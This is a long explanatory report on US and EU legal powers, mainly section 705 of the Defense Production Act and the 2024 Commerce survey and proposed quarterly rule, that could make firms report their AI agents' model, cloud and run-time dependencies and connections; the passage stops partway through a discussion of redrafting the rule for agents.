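# Legal powers to make firms report what their AI systems depend on and connect to

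## What would be reported, and what a reporting power consists of

A reporting power is a legal authority to make a person or firm produce or keep information, backed by a sanction. Governments have long used such powers to track bank lending, company accounts and industrial capacity. In the last few years, firms have begun to hand work to AI agents. These agents rely on models, cloud computers and online services that other companies run, and they sometimes deal with one another. No public body has complete information about these links. Several laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom could provide some of it, though their drafters mostly had other aims. Some laws allow an agency to make a single demand, while others require reports at fixed intervals or after an accident. Still others make suppliers inform their customers, require financial firms to file registers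 of their technology contracts, or put the supplier itself under supervision.

### Agents and their links

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, services or other agents. It consists of a model, usually a large language model, and ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions in its output. Engineers call this software scaffolding or a harness. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. An agent paying an invoice might read it, look up the supplier's bank details, find that they have changed since last month, and call a second service to check the new account before issuing the payment.

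Anyone who drafts a demand for information about agents has to define them, and there is no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. Instead of choosing among the competing definitions, it uses practical tests, such as whether a system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sets no minimum number of tool calls. It describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions.

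The EU's AI Act has no category of "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many systems) are enough to cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the omission of the category as deliberate, since the Act regulates systems and not ways of building them. Omitting it works for a law with broad duties but less well for a questionnaire, because two banks that count their agents by different tests will return figures that can't be added together.

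A dependency is something an AI system needs in order to work, such as a model, a cloud host or a data service. An interconnection is a link through which two systems exchange data, instructions or money, whether or not either needs the other. Many links are both. For example, an agent that sends every request to a model on the developer's servers needs that model and exchanges data with it. But a bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines depends on the model without having a live link to the developer. A bank's agent may also settle a one-off invoice with a stranger's agent, which is an interconnection even though neither agent depends on the other.

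Because of this distinction, a form that lists important suppliers shows dependencies but misses the stranger's agent. A log of network traffic includes the agent among thousands of other addresses, but doesn't show which address would halt the bank's payments if it failed.

A run-time connection is a link that an agent makes while working, and that no contract or design document listed beforehand. Technical standards have made such links easy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to discover and use tools; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares it to USB. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent find other agents and delegate tasks to them, including agents from other vendors or organisations. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP at the end of 2025, and that six supported A2A, all of them business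 platforms. These counts are a year old and measure support rather than use, and a cautious firm can restrict its agents to a fixed list of tools.

### Why a supervisor would want a map

With a map of dependencies, a bank supervisor could work out which banks would be unable to make payments if one developer's model went offline for a day. The list might be long, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The researchers say this shared reliance means that price changes, outages or safety regressions could hurt many users at once. But their sample included only publicly available products for general tasks, so a payment agent that a bank builds for itself would not have qualified. Nine of the 30 agents also let the customer choose among model providers, which may reduce the dependence.

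The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, finds the same concentration in hardware and cloud computing. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report whose final version the Bank of Japan has since announced, also describes a risk that can arise without an outage. Firms that use the same models or data may behave alike, so in a falling market they could all sell together. The FSB also notes that a supplier may change the model its product uses without adequate notice, so a bank can acquire a new dependency without deciding to.

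A map of interconnections would help identify who would receive false instructions if one firm's agent started sending them. The FSB warns that a compromised or faulty agent can disrupt the databases, other agents and application programming interfaces (APIs, through which programs exchange requests) that it connects to, and that several agents together may behave in unforeseen ways. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, cites Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI on a similar risk, that one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to others.

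The risk of concentration is easier to document than the risk of cascades. A researcher can use product documentation to count the agents that use each model. An investigator tracing a fault from firm to firm would need records from every firm on the path. The FSB (2025) found that authorities face data gaps and lack standard taxonomies even for monitoring AI adoption in finance.

### A payment agent and its five links

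Take a bank that operates in the EU, the UK and the US and uses an agent to pay invoices. Five links matter.

1. The bank to the vendor that sold it the agent. The two have a contract, and the bank has a copy.
2. The vendor to the developer of the model inside the agent. Here it is the vendor that holds the contract.
3. The model to its cloud host, the company whose data centres run it.
4. The agent to a web service that it picks at run time, say an online company register where it checks that a payee exists.
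5. The agent to another firm's agent, say the one that the payee uses to send invoices and chase payment. The bank has no contract with that firm.

Real chains are more complicated. Cloud companies offer models from outside developers (Schnurr 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*), so the vendor may have a contract with the cloud host but not with the developer. The vendor's product may also contain several agents. Schnurr's example is a financial adviser that combines a data analyst, a trading analyst, an execution agent and a risk evaluator. In such systems each agent runs on its own model, so link 2 is really four links, perhaps to four developers. The firm at the end of such a chain may not know who all the suppliers above it are, and those suppliers may not know what their products end up doing.

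With the web service in link 4, it is nearly normal for the operator not to know about the connection, because it begins only when the agent makes it. Schnurr, writing about AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, observes that the operator of a web service may not know that such a system is using it, and considers a written agreement infeasible for services that a system reaches ad hoc.

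The payee's agent in link 5 also raises a problem of identity. Only seven of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifiers and address ranges that a website could use to verify them. Six looked much like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The payee's firm might therefore have a complete log of its visitors and still be unable to tell that the bank's agent was among them.

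### The parts of a reporting power

Every reporting power has the same nine parts. The table illustrates them with an invented example, an annual order requiring banks to report on their AI suppliers.

| Part | What it settles | The invented order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand | The public body that holds the power | The banking supervisor |
| Addressee | The person or firm that the power can bind | Licensed banks |
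| Trigger | The event that starts the duty | The end of the calendar year |
| Content | What the addressee must report | Each AI supplier's name and the service it supports |
| Frequency | Whether the duty recurs, and how often | Once a year |
| Recipient | Who gets the information, and who else may see it | The supervisor alone |
| Confidentiality | What the recipient may publish or pass on | Totals only |
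| Sanction | What happens to an addressee that refuses or lies | A daily fine |
| Statutory purpose | The aim for which the legislature granted the power | The safety of banks |

In the case of the payment agent, this order would require the bank to report the vendor's name. The bank would have to report the developer's name only if "supplier" included suppliers of suppliers, and it would then have to ask the vendor, which the order does not bind. The company register and the payee's agent would not be reported, because neither has a supply contract with the bank. A drafter could extend the order to technology vendors, so that the vendor would have to report the developer's name itself. Or the drafter could require the bank to report every outside system with which the agent exchanged instructions. That would include the payee's agent, but the list would be very long and would be out of date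 after the agent's next working day.

The statutory purpose limits all the other parts. An agency may demand only what serves the aim the legislature named, and a court can set aside a demand that does not. Under the invented order, the supervisor could defend asking which model the payment agent runs on, but would find it harder to defend asking how the developer trained that model.

Two voluntary requests for information illustrate the value of sanctions and confidentiality. In January 2026 NIST asked the public how firms manage their agents' interactions with web services and other agents, and how to track the volume of such traffic on the open internet. A map would need to answer similar questions. But nobody had to reply, and NIST said it would post the relevant comments without redaction. It told respondents to leave out confidential business information, which may well include a firm's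 list of suppliers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies in their index four weeks to correct the entries, and received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

### Obtaining records and creating them

A power to obtain existing records lets an agency collect the contracts, invoices, emails and logs that a firm already has. A power to make firms create records goes further, because the firm must compile a list, answer questions in writing or log events from some date onward. The difference matters little for the link between the bank and its vendor, since there is a contract on file, but much more for the agent's visit to the company register. If a supervisor demands every document showing which web services the agent used in March, and nobody had switched on logging, the bank can comply in full by truthfully replying that it has none. A new duty to keep logs would cover April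 onward, but not March.

Whether logs exist depends on the product. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave users detailed traces of their actions. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public material and correspondence with developers, so some vendors may hold logs they do not advertise.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically, and Article 19 requires their providers to keep those logs to the extent they control them. Under the European Commission's timetable, the requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Schnurr points out that the condition about control creates a practical difficulty, because when a system reaches a model or service through an API, the system's provider typically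 has no access to the logs at the other end. With cloud services, the provider may have partial access or none.

A duty to create records can therefore cover only what the addressee can observe. The bank can log the address its agent contacted, the message it sent and the reply it received, but not which model the payee's agent runs on or what that agent did next. The volume of records is also a problem. The FSB says an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards one goal, so a drafter has to decide whether to require a record of every call or only of those that moved money.

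### The legal instruments

How firmly a demand binds a firm depends on the legal instrument behind it. A statute is an act of a legislature such as Congress or the UK Parliament. Reporting powers over firms usually rest on statutes, such as the Defense Production Act, which the US government used to survey AI companies in 2024. In American and British usage, a regulation is a binding rule that an agency or minister makes under authority from a statute. An EU regulation is itself a law, which the EU's legislature adopts and which applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is one, and so is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in finance. Supervisory guidance explains how an authority reads the rules or what it expects of firms, and is not binding by itself. ITdaily's *European Commission clarifies definition of AI systems* notes this about the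 Commission's guidelines, and the FSB says the same of all its own work. An executive order is a written direction from the US president to federal agencies. It can tell an agency to use a power over firms that Congress has already granted, but it ordinarily cannot create a new one.

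## The Defense Production Act and the 2024 survey of AI companies

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Part of it instructed the Commerce Department to make AI companies report on their largest models and computing clusters. The order relied for this on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the US Congress passed in the first months of the Korean War so that the government could steer industry towards military needs. Title I of the Act lets the President require firms to fill defence orders before other orders, and Title III lets the President finance new production through loans, guarantees and purchases. The power to require firms to provide information is in section 705, among the general provisions of Title VII.

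### Section 705

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" allow for an ordinary questionnaire. The President may also require reports, order people to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. A questionnaire to named firms can go out sooner than a regulation, which normally needs at least 30 days of public comment under the Act.

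The addressee can be "any person", which Congress defined to include individuals, companies, partnerships, and state and local governments. It can be any size and need not have a government contract.

The power to require record-keeping may matter most for AI agents, because it would let the government order a bank to log its agent's connections from a given date and report them later.

The section covers only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, which includes studying whether US industry can support the national defence. Before an inquiry starts, a competent official must define its scope and purpose. The government must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. That condition could hinder a survey of banks, because banking supervisors may already hold some of the data.

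A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would do little to deter a large AI company, though the prison term might deter the executive who signs the refusal. A company can't simply pay the fine and stay silent, because the government can also go to a federal court. If a firm defies a subpoena, the court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 also allows injunctions against other violations of the Act.

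Firms can ask for what they submit to be kept confidential. Officials may then disclose it only if the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a firm that refuses to answer. Commerce could compile a record of which banks rely on which model, but the banks would probably never see it because of this rule.

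### From the President to the Bureau of Industry and Security

Presidents delegate this work. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012, divides the Act's main powers among departments by subject. Agriculture handles food, for example, and the Energy Department handles energy. Commerce handles the materials and services that no other department covers, which in practice include software and cloud computing. Each department head may use the Title VII powers to carry out these functions, and may delegate them within the department. Commerce has delegated its survey work to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency better known for export controls. The Bureau's rules for its industrial surveys have been public since 2015.

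The 2012 order is still in use, with amendments. A September 2026 order let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently of each other, according to a staff report on a local news site, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). An inquiry into agents at power companies might therefore fall to one of those departments instead of Commerce.

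The Bureau's ordinary surveys have little to do with AI safety. On 16 November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement from the Department of War (the Pentagon) that the Bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The survey is meant to find out how the cost and time of qualifying printed parts limit their use by defence suppliers. This is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950, which was for the government to ask manufacturers what stops them from making more of the parts it needs. The Bureau could also ask these firms which AI agents they use to order materials, and which models those agents run on, without changing the nature of the survey much.

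### The order and the survey

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report continuously on:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
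- who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

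The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and computing power.

The order set provisional thresholds for reporting. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered any cluster that sat in one data centre, had internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. Real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

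The Bureau issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said companies would have to tell the department each time they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data. On 29 January the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. The Bureau later described the survey as a pilot.

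Commerce has not released a list of the recipients or a summary of their answers, and the confidentiality rule in section 705 gives it good reason not to. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many firms replied in full or whether the government learned much that the developers had not already published.

The order's questions would have revealed little about the bank's payment agent. The model's developer and the cloud host might each have reported, if they passed the thresholds, but neither had to say that a vendor had built an agent on the model or that a bank had bought it. The question about who possessed the weights might have exposed link 3, between the model and its host, if the host kept a copy, but it would have revealed nothing about the company register or the payee's agent. Biden's advisers wanted an inventory of powerful models and machines, which would record very few of the connections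 between them.

The Bureau had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to keep collecting reports, along with the definitions and thresholds in section 4.2. It did not affect section 705, since only Congress can repeal a statute. Executive Order 13603 and the Bureau's survey rules also remained in place. So Commerce could send AI companies a new survey under the authority already delegated to it, without a new executive order, as long as the Act is in force and the questions serve the Act's purposes.

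### The dispute over the Act's purpose

Critics at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and at the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, disputed that the 2024 questions served those purposes. They argued that the Act is about production and that Biden was using it to regulate safety.

The text gives them some support. Section 705 serves the "administration of this Act", and under the Act the President mostly places priority orders and finances factories. A red-team test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons reveals little about how much computing or software American industry can supply. If any worry about a product could justify a demand for information, section 705 would cover the whole economy, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to grant so broad a power among the miscellaneous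 provisions of Title VII.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He objects to the subsidies, but the same definition also governs questionnaires.

The reply rests on two passages in the Act. One, the clause on industry studies, allows the government to collect information for a study even when it has no plan to order or finance anything. An official studying whether the AI industry can support the armed forces might reasonably ask whether its models are reliable enough for military use. Executive Order 14110 uses this reasoning when it says the reports would help ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI".

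The other passage defines national defence to include military and energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), notes that Congress added emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure in later amendments, so the breadth is deliberate. Critical infrastructure can be "cyber-based", but it must be so vital that its loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes economic security and public health.

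This reply defends a demand for a list of AI suppliers much better than it defends the demand for red-team results, where the critics' point has real force. Congress, in the Act's opening statement of policy, asked departments that buy for the national defence to assess the industrial base continuously, and specifically the availability of production sources, "including subcontractors and suppliers". If a missile manufacturer's planning software stops when one cloud company has an outage, that is a weakness in a production source.

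They could still dispute which firms the government may study. Congress defined the "domestic industrial base" as sources that provide, or could reasonably be expected to provide, materials or services for national defence requirements. The clause on industry studies refers instead to the "United States industrial base", which Congress did not define. If the two phrases mean the same thing, the government may not study a firm that no one would expect to help meet defence needs, although it might still question that firm as a witness about firms it may study. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on these points.

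### A demand for agent connections

Suppose the Bureau sent out a new survey about the AI agents that firms operate. For each agent, a firm would have to name the model, the cloud host, and every web service and outside agent that the agent exchanged instructions with during one month. How well section 705 supports this demand depends on what the agent does.

The Bureau could most easily justify questions to a defence contractor whose agent orders aircraft parts. If the model behind the agent went offline, deliveries to the air force might slow down, so a question about that model is clearly about production. The same applies to many of the connections the agent makes at run time. When it negotiates a delivery date with a parts supplier's agent, both are working in a defence supply chain, which fits the Act's policy on subcontractors and suppliers well. The Bureau would find it harder to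 justify requiring a record of every weather forecast the agent looked up, though it could argue that false data from any source might disrupt an order.

An agent that schedules repairs at a power station is a fairly simple case among agents in critical infrastructure, since the definition of national defence includes energy production. The bank's payment agent is less clear. US policy counts financial services among the critical infrastructure sectors, but the statutory test concerns systems whose loss would be debilitating, and one bank paying its invoices late would not debilitate the country. The government would have a better argument if several of the largest banks made payments through the same model. It would have to ask the banks to find out whether they do, which is itself a reason for a study.

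That argument would cover links 1 to 3, from the bank to the vendor, the developer and the cloud host. The bank may know only the vendor, but section 705 applies to "any person", so the Bureau could send the same questions to the vendor and the developer and combine their answers. This is an advantage over powers that bind only licensed banks.

Link 4, to the company register, needs more justification. The Bureau might argue that a corrupted register could misdirect payments at many banks at once, and ask the banks which registers their agents consult. A monthly total for each register would probably serve that purpose as well as a full log and be easier to defend as necessary.

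For link 5, the Bureau could ask the bank for its own record that an outside agent had made contact. Sending a questionnaire to the payee would be harder to justify if the payee were, say, a florist, whose agent has no evident part in national defence. The bank may also be unable to identify the firm behind the agent.

The Act is also harder to use against a payee abroad. Congress applied it to the United States and its territories. An American court can enforce a subpoena against a person who is found, lives or does business in its district. This would include many foreign companies, but not a small supplier with no American presence.

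The government's case is weakest for ordinary commercial agents, such as a shopping agent that compares shoe prices and bargains with retailers' agents. The government could point out that the same models and data centres serve both shoppers and soldiers. To study how much computing a developer could offer the armed forces in a crisis, it would need to know how much the developer's other customers already use. That would justify asking the developer for totals, and perhaps for the names of its largest customers, but not for a list of the shoe shops the agent contacted on a particular day.

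The government could argue more broadly that the whole network of commercial agents is critical infrastructure, like the internet. If a court agreed, section 705 would cover almost every connection. The argument would also confirm the critics' fear that the definition has no practical limit. Evidence that failures spread from commercial agents to essential services would make the argument more persuasive, but a survey would be one of the few ways to get that evidence.

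Many agents do not clearly belong to one of these groups. A vendor may sell the same product to the aircraft company, the bank and the florist without knowing what each does with it, so a survey of vendors would collect many commercial links along with the relevant ones. A survey of defence contractors, power companies and large banks would be narrower and legally safer, but each firm would see only its own end of a connection.

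### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act is temporary. Section 717 sets an end date for nearly all of Titles I, III and VII, which Congress must extend to keep them in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. In the past 40 years it has let them lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

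A few provisions of the Defense Production Act are permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists them, including the section that protects firms from liability for obeying orders under the Act. Section 705 is not among them. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not place new priority contracts during the 2025 lapse, but the protection from liability continued.

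The effect of a lapse on the information power is less certain, because section 705 has its own time limit. The President holds the power "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". A government lawyer could argue that surveys may therefore continue for two years after the rest of the Act expires. A company's lawyer would answer that section 717 terminates section 705 along with most of Title VII, so there is no power left to extend. A cautious agency would not rely on the first reading to start a large survey. Under section 706, the government can still prosecute offences committed before a lapse, such as ignoring a survey.

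*119th Congress Public Law 37* (2025), a spending law of 12 November 2025, ended the most recent lapse and extended the Act to 30 January 2026. The annual defence authorisation law then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update of *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A stopgap spending law, which the President signed on 2 September 2026, now extends the Act to 11 December 2026. That law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

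Congress left the next renewal until late. On 30 November, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers still had no replacement for the stopgap. On 7 December, Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that there was still no deal. Senate leaders were preparing a large package that might include the annual defence policy bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill.

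A House proposal dated 8 December, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would continue government funding to 19 March 2027. Extending funding would not by itself keep section 705 in force. The September stopgap, printed in the Congressional Record under the heading *AGOA Extension Act*, funds the government in one division and renews expiring laws in another, so the Defense Production Act needs its own extension.

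Congress is also considering a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment to the defence bill that repeats some of H.R. 7688's language, so parts of H.R. 7688 could become law that way.

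The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, with the same increase for officials who break confidentiality. The higher fine would matter to smaller vendors, but it is small for the largest AI developers, for whom the threat of a court order would still matter more.

Other parts of the bill would change which survey questions the government could justify. The Congressional Research Service explains that the bill would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make it easier to survey the agents that hospitals use to order medicines. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology to consider AI and other fields. But it would restrict priority orders under Title I to declared emergencies. Outside those emergencies, the Bureau would find it harder to argue that a survey helped to administer Title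 I, and would have to rely more on the clause about industry studies.

The bill would also bar the President from using information collected under these powers to obtain sensitive personal data, defined as information whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. A payment agent's log contains much of this data, since many payees are individuals with names, debts and bank accounts. The Bureau could still ask which outside systems the agent had contacted, and how often. But it would probably have to leave out the messages, which are often the only evidence of what one agent told another to do.

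## The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports

The January 2024 survey gave the Bureau of Industry and Security a single set of answers. To keep them current, the Bureau proposed requiring regular reports. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, again relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act and would have added section 702.7 to the Bureau's rules for industrial surveys. The Bureau never put the rule into force, but it did work out the dates, definitions and follow-up steps that a regular report on AI agents would also need.

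### How the procedure would work

The duty would fall on any "covered U.S. person". This means a US citizen or permanent resident, anyone located in the United States, or an organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. The organisations covered include universities and research centres as well as companies.

Such a person would have to email the Bureau if it was carrying out either of two "applicable activities", or planned to within six months. These are conducting a very large training run and acquiring, building or coming into possession of a very large computing cluster. Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notice would list the applicable activities planned until 15 October, so a training run planned well in advance would appear in two notices before it began.

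The Bureau would reply to a notice with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 for each further attempt. If the Bureau asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time.

Suppose a developer gives notice on 15 April of a training run that will start in August. The Bureau sends its questions on 1 May and gets answers on 31 May. On 10 June it says the cybersecurity section is incomplete, and the developer sends a new version by 24 June. The Bureau sends a last query on 1 July, with an answer due on 8 July. The developer's next notice is due on 15 July. The proposal sets no deadline for the Bureau's own questions, so if the Bureau took longer to send them, the answers could arrive after training had begun.

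A company that stopped these activities would still have to confirm for each of the next seven quarters that it had "no applicable activities". A developer whose last notice was in July 2025 would send confirmations from October 2025 to April 2027. The confirmations would help the Bureau tell a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped reporting.

### The thresholds and the burden

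A training run would trigger the duty if it used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. The Bureau planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which have a lower threshold.

For clusters, the Bureau kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Companies would have to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. They would use a chip's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher rates manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

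The Bureau estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. The Bureau expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, although the Commerce Secretary could limit the growth by updating the thresholds.

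### The questions

The Bureau's questions would have to address the executive order's three topics: training, model weights and red-team tests. These cover how a company builds, guards and tests a model, but don't require it to say who uses the model. The questions would also have to cover other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

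The fourth topic is open-ended, and the proposal adds that the questions "may not be limited to" the four topics. The Bureau could use either passage to ask about deployment. Its justification for the rule would support such questions, because it is largely about what happens when manufacturers build these models into other products, such as military aircraft and cybersecurity software. The Bureau warned that these products may behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents. On this reasoning, it could ask a developer which defence manufacturers had built agents on its model and what had gone wrong with those agents.

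Most of the Bureau's industrial surveys already include questions about supply chains. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires approval for such surveys, and the Bureau intended to send the AI questions under the approval it already had.

A developer could object that a list of its customers does not show whether a model is safe. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them, and here those items are training, weights and tests. The Bureau would reply that the phrase about national security risks does not mention models. That reply is reasonable if the Bureau is asking about missile manufacturers, but much less so if it is asking about every firm that has bought access to the model.

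Even if the Bureau won this argument, it could ask the questions only of companies that had crossed a threshold. The developer in the five-link example could name the vendor of the payment agent, or the cloud company that resells the model to the vendor, but might not know that the bank exists.

### The comments

The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. It particularly wanted views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive".

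Some civil-society groups and researchers wanted the Bureau to collect more information. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for: Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended expanding the quarterly reports to reflect red-team results and safety practices more accurately. It also proposed a confidential channel for workers at the reporting companies, and a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly called for a voluntary way for individual staff and third parties to report, and for a larger role for outside evaluators and civil-society groups.

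A chip registry would help identify the cloud hosts in link 3, but would not show which agents ran on their machines. A channel for voluntary reports from third parties might be more useful for agents. For example, an engineer at the vendor might know that six banks' payment agents would all stop if one model did, and could tell the Bureau without being asked. But volunteers report what worries them, so their reports would not give the Bureau a complete map of dependencies.

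Under the proposal, companies might have to tell the government every quarter how they guard their models. Those details would be very useful to a thief. The Bureau said that section 705 would protect everything companies submitted. That section restricts officials from disclosing the information but doesn't stop hackers from stealing it, which may be why the Bureau asked for advice on storage.

### What became of the proposal

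The proposal has no legal force, and nothing in the federal record suggests that the Bureau is about to revive it.

The Bureau's autumn 2024 agenda of planned rules listed the reporting rule at the final rule stage, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, but the spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at that stage, according to the newsletter's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the rule, since an agency can leave an old entry in place.

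The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* does not list the rule among the Bureau's priorities for the 2026 financial year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a law firm's summary of the department's latest agenda, does not list it either, even among the withdrawn rules. But the summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the rule's absence from it doesn't prove much.

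The White House's list of rules under review is better evidence. The Bureau had classed its proposal as a significant regulatory action, and such rules normally go to the White House before publication. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, which has entries up to 4 December 2026, includes only one pending rule from the Bureau, on separating lithium isotopes. The Bureau has not made the reporting rule final, and there is no sign of a formal withdrawal, so the rule is best described as dormant.

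The AI rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 was a chip-export rule, not the reporting rule. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau sent "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) explains that the draft would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. In the federal rulemaking system, the chip-export rule has the number 0694-AJ90 and the reporting rule has 0694-AJ55.

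To revive the quarterly reports, the Bureau would have to rewrite their justification, which relies heavily on the revoked order. Section 705 could support a new version without that order. If the new version covered agents, the Bureau would also need to invite comments again, because firms such as banks had no reason in 2024 to comment on a rule for model developers.

### Redrafting the rule for agent connections

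The rule's two-step procedure would suit agents well. Thousands of firms could each send the Bureau a short notice that they operated agents, and the Bureau could then send detailed questions to the few dozen whose agents mattered most. But four parts of the rule would have to change.

| Part | 2024 proposal | Version for agent connections |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A training run or cluster above a computing threshold | Operating or supplying agents that act on outside systems, above a set volume |
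| Addressee | In practice, developers of the largest models and holders of the largest clusters | Also the firms that sell agents and the firms that use them |
| Content | Training, weights, red-team tests and other safety matters | Models, hosts, tools, outside services and outside agents |
| Frequency | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | When a fixed supplier changes; quarterly, looking back, for run-time connections |

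**Trigger.** The bank in the five-link example does not train any models. The proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and an agent that pays an invoice uses a model that has already learned. Paying invoices therefore does not count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, however many the bank pays.

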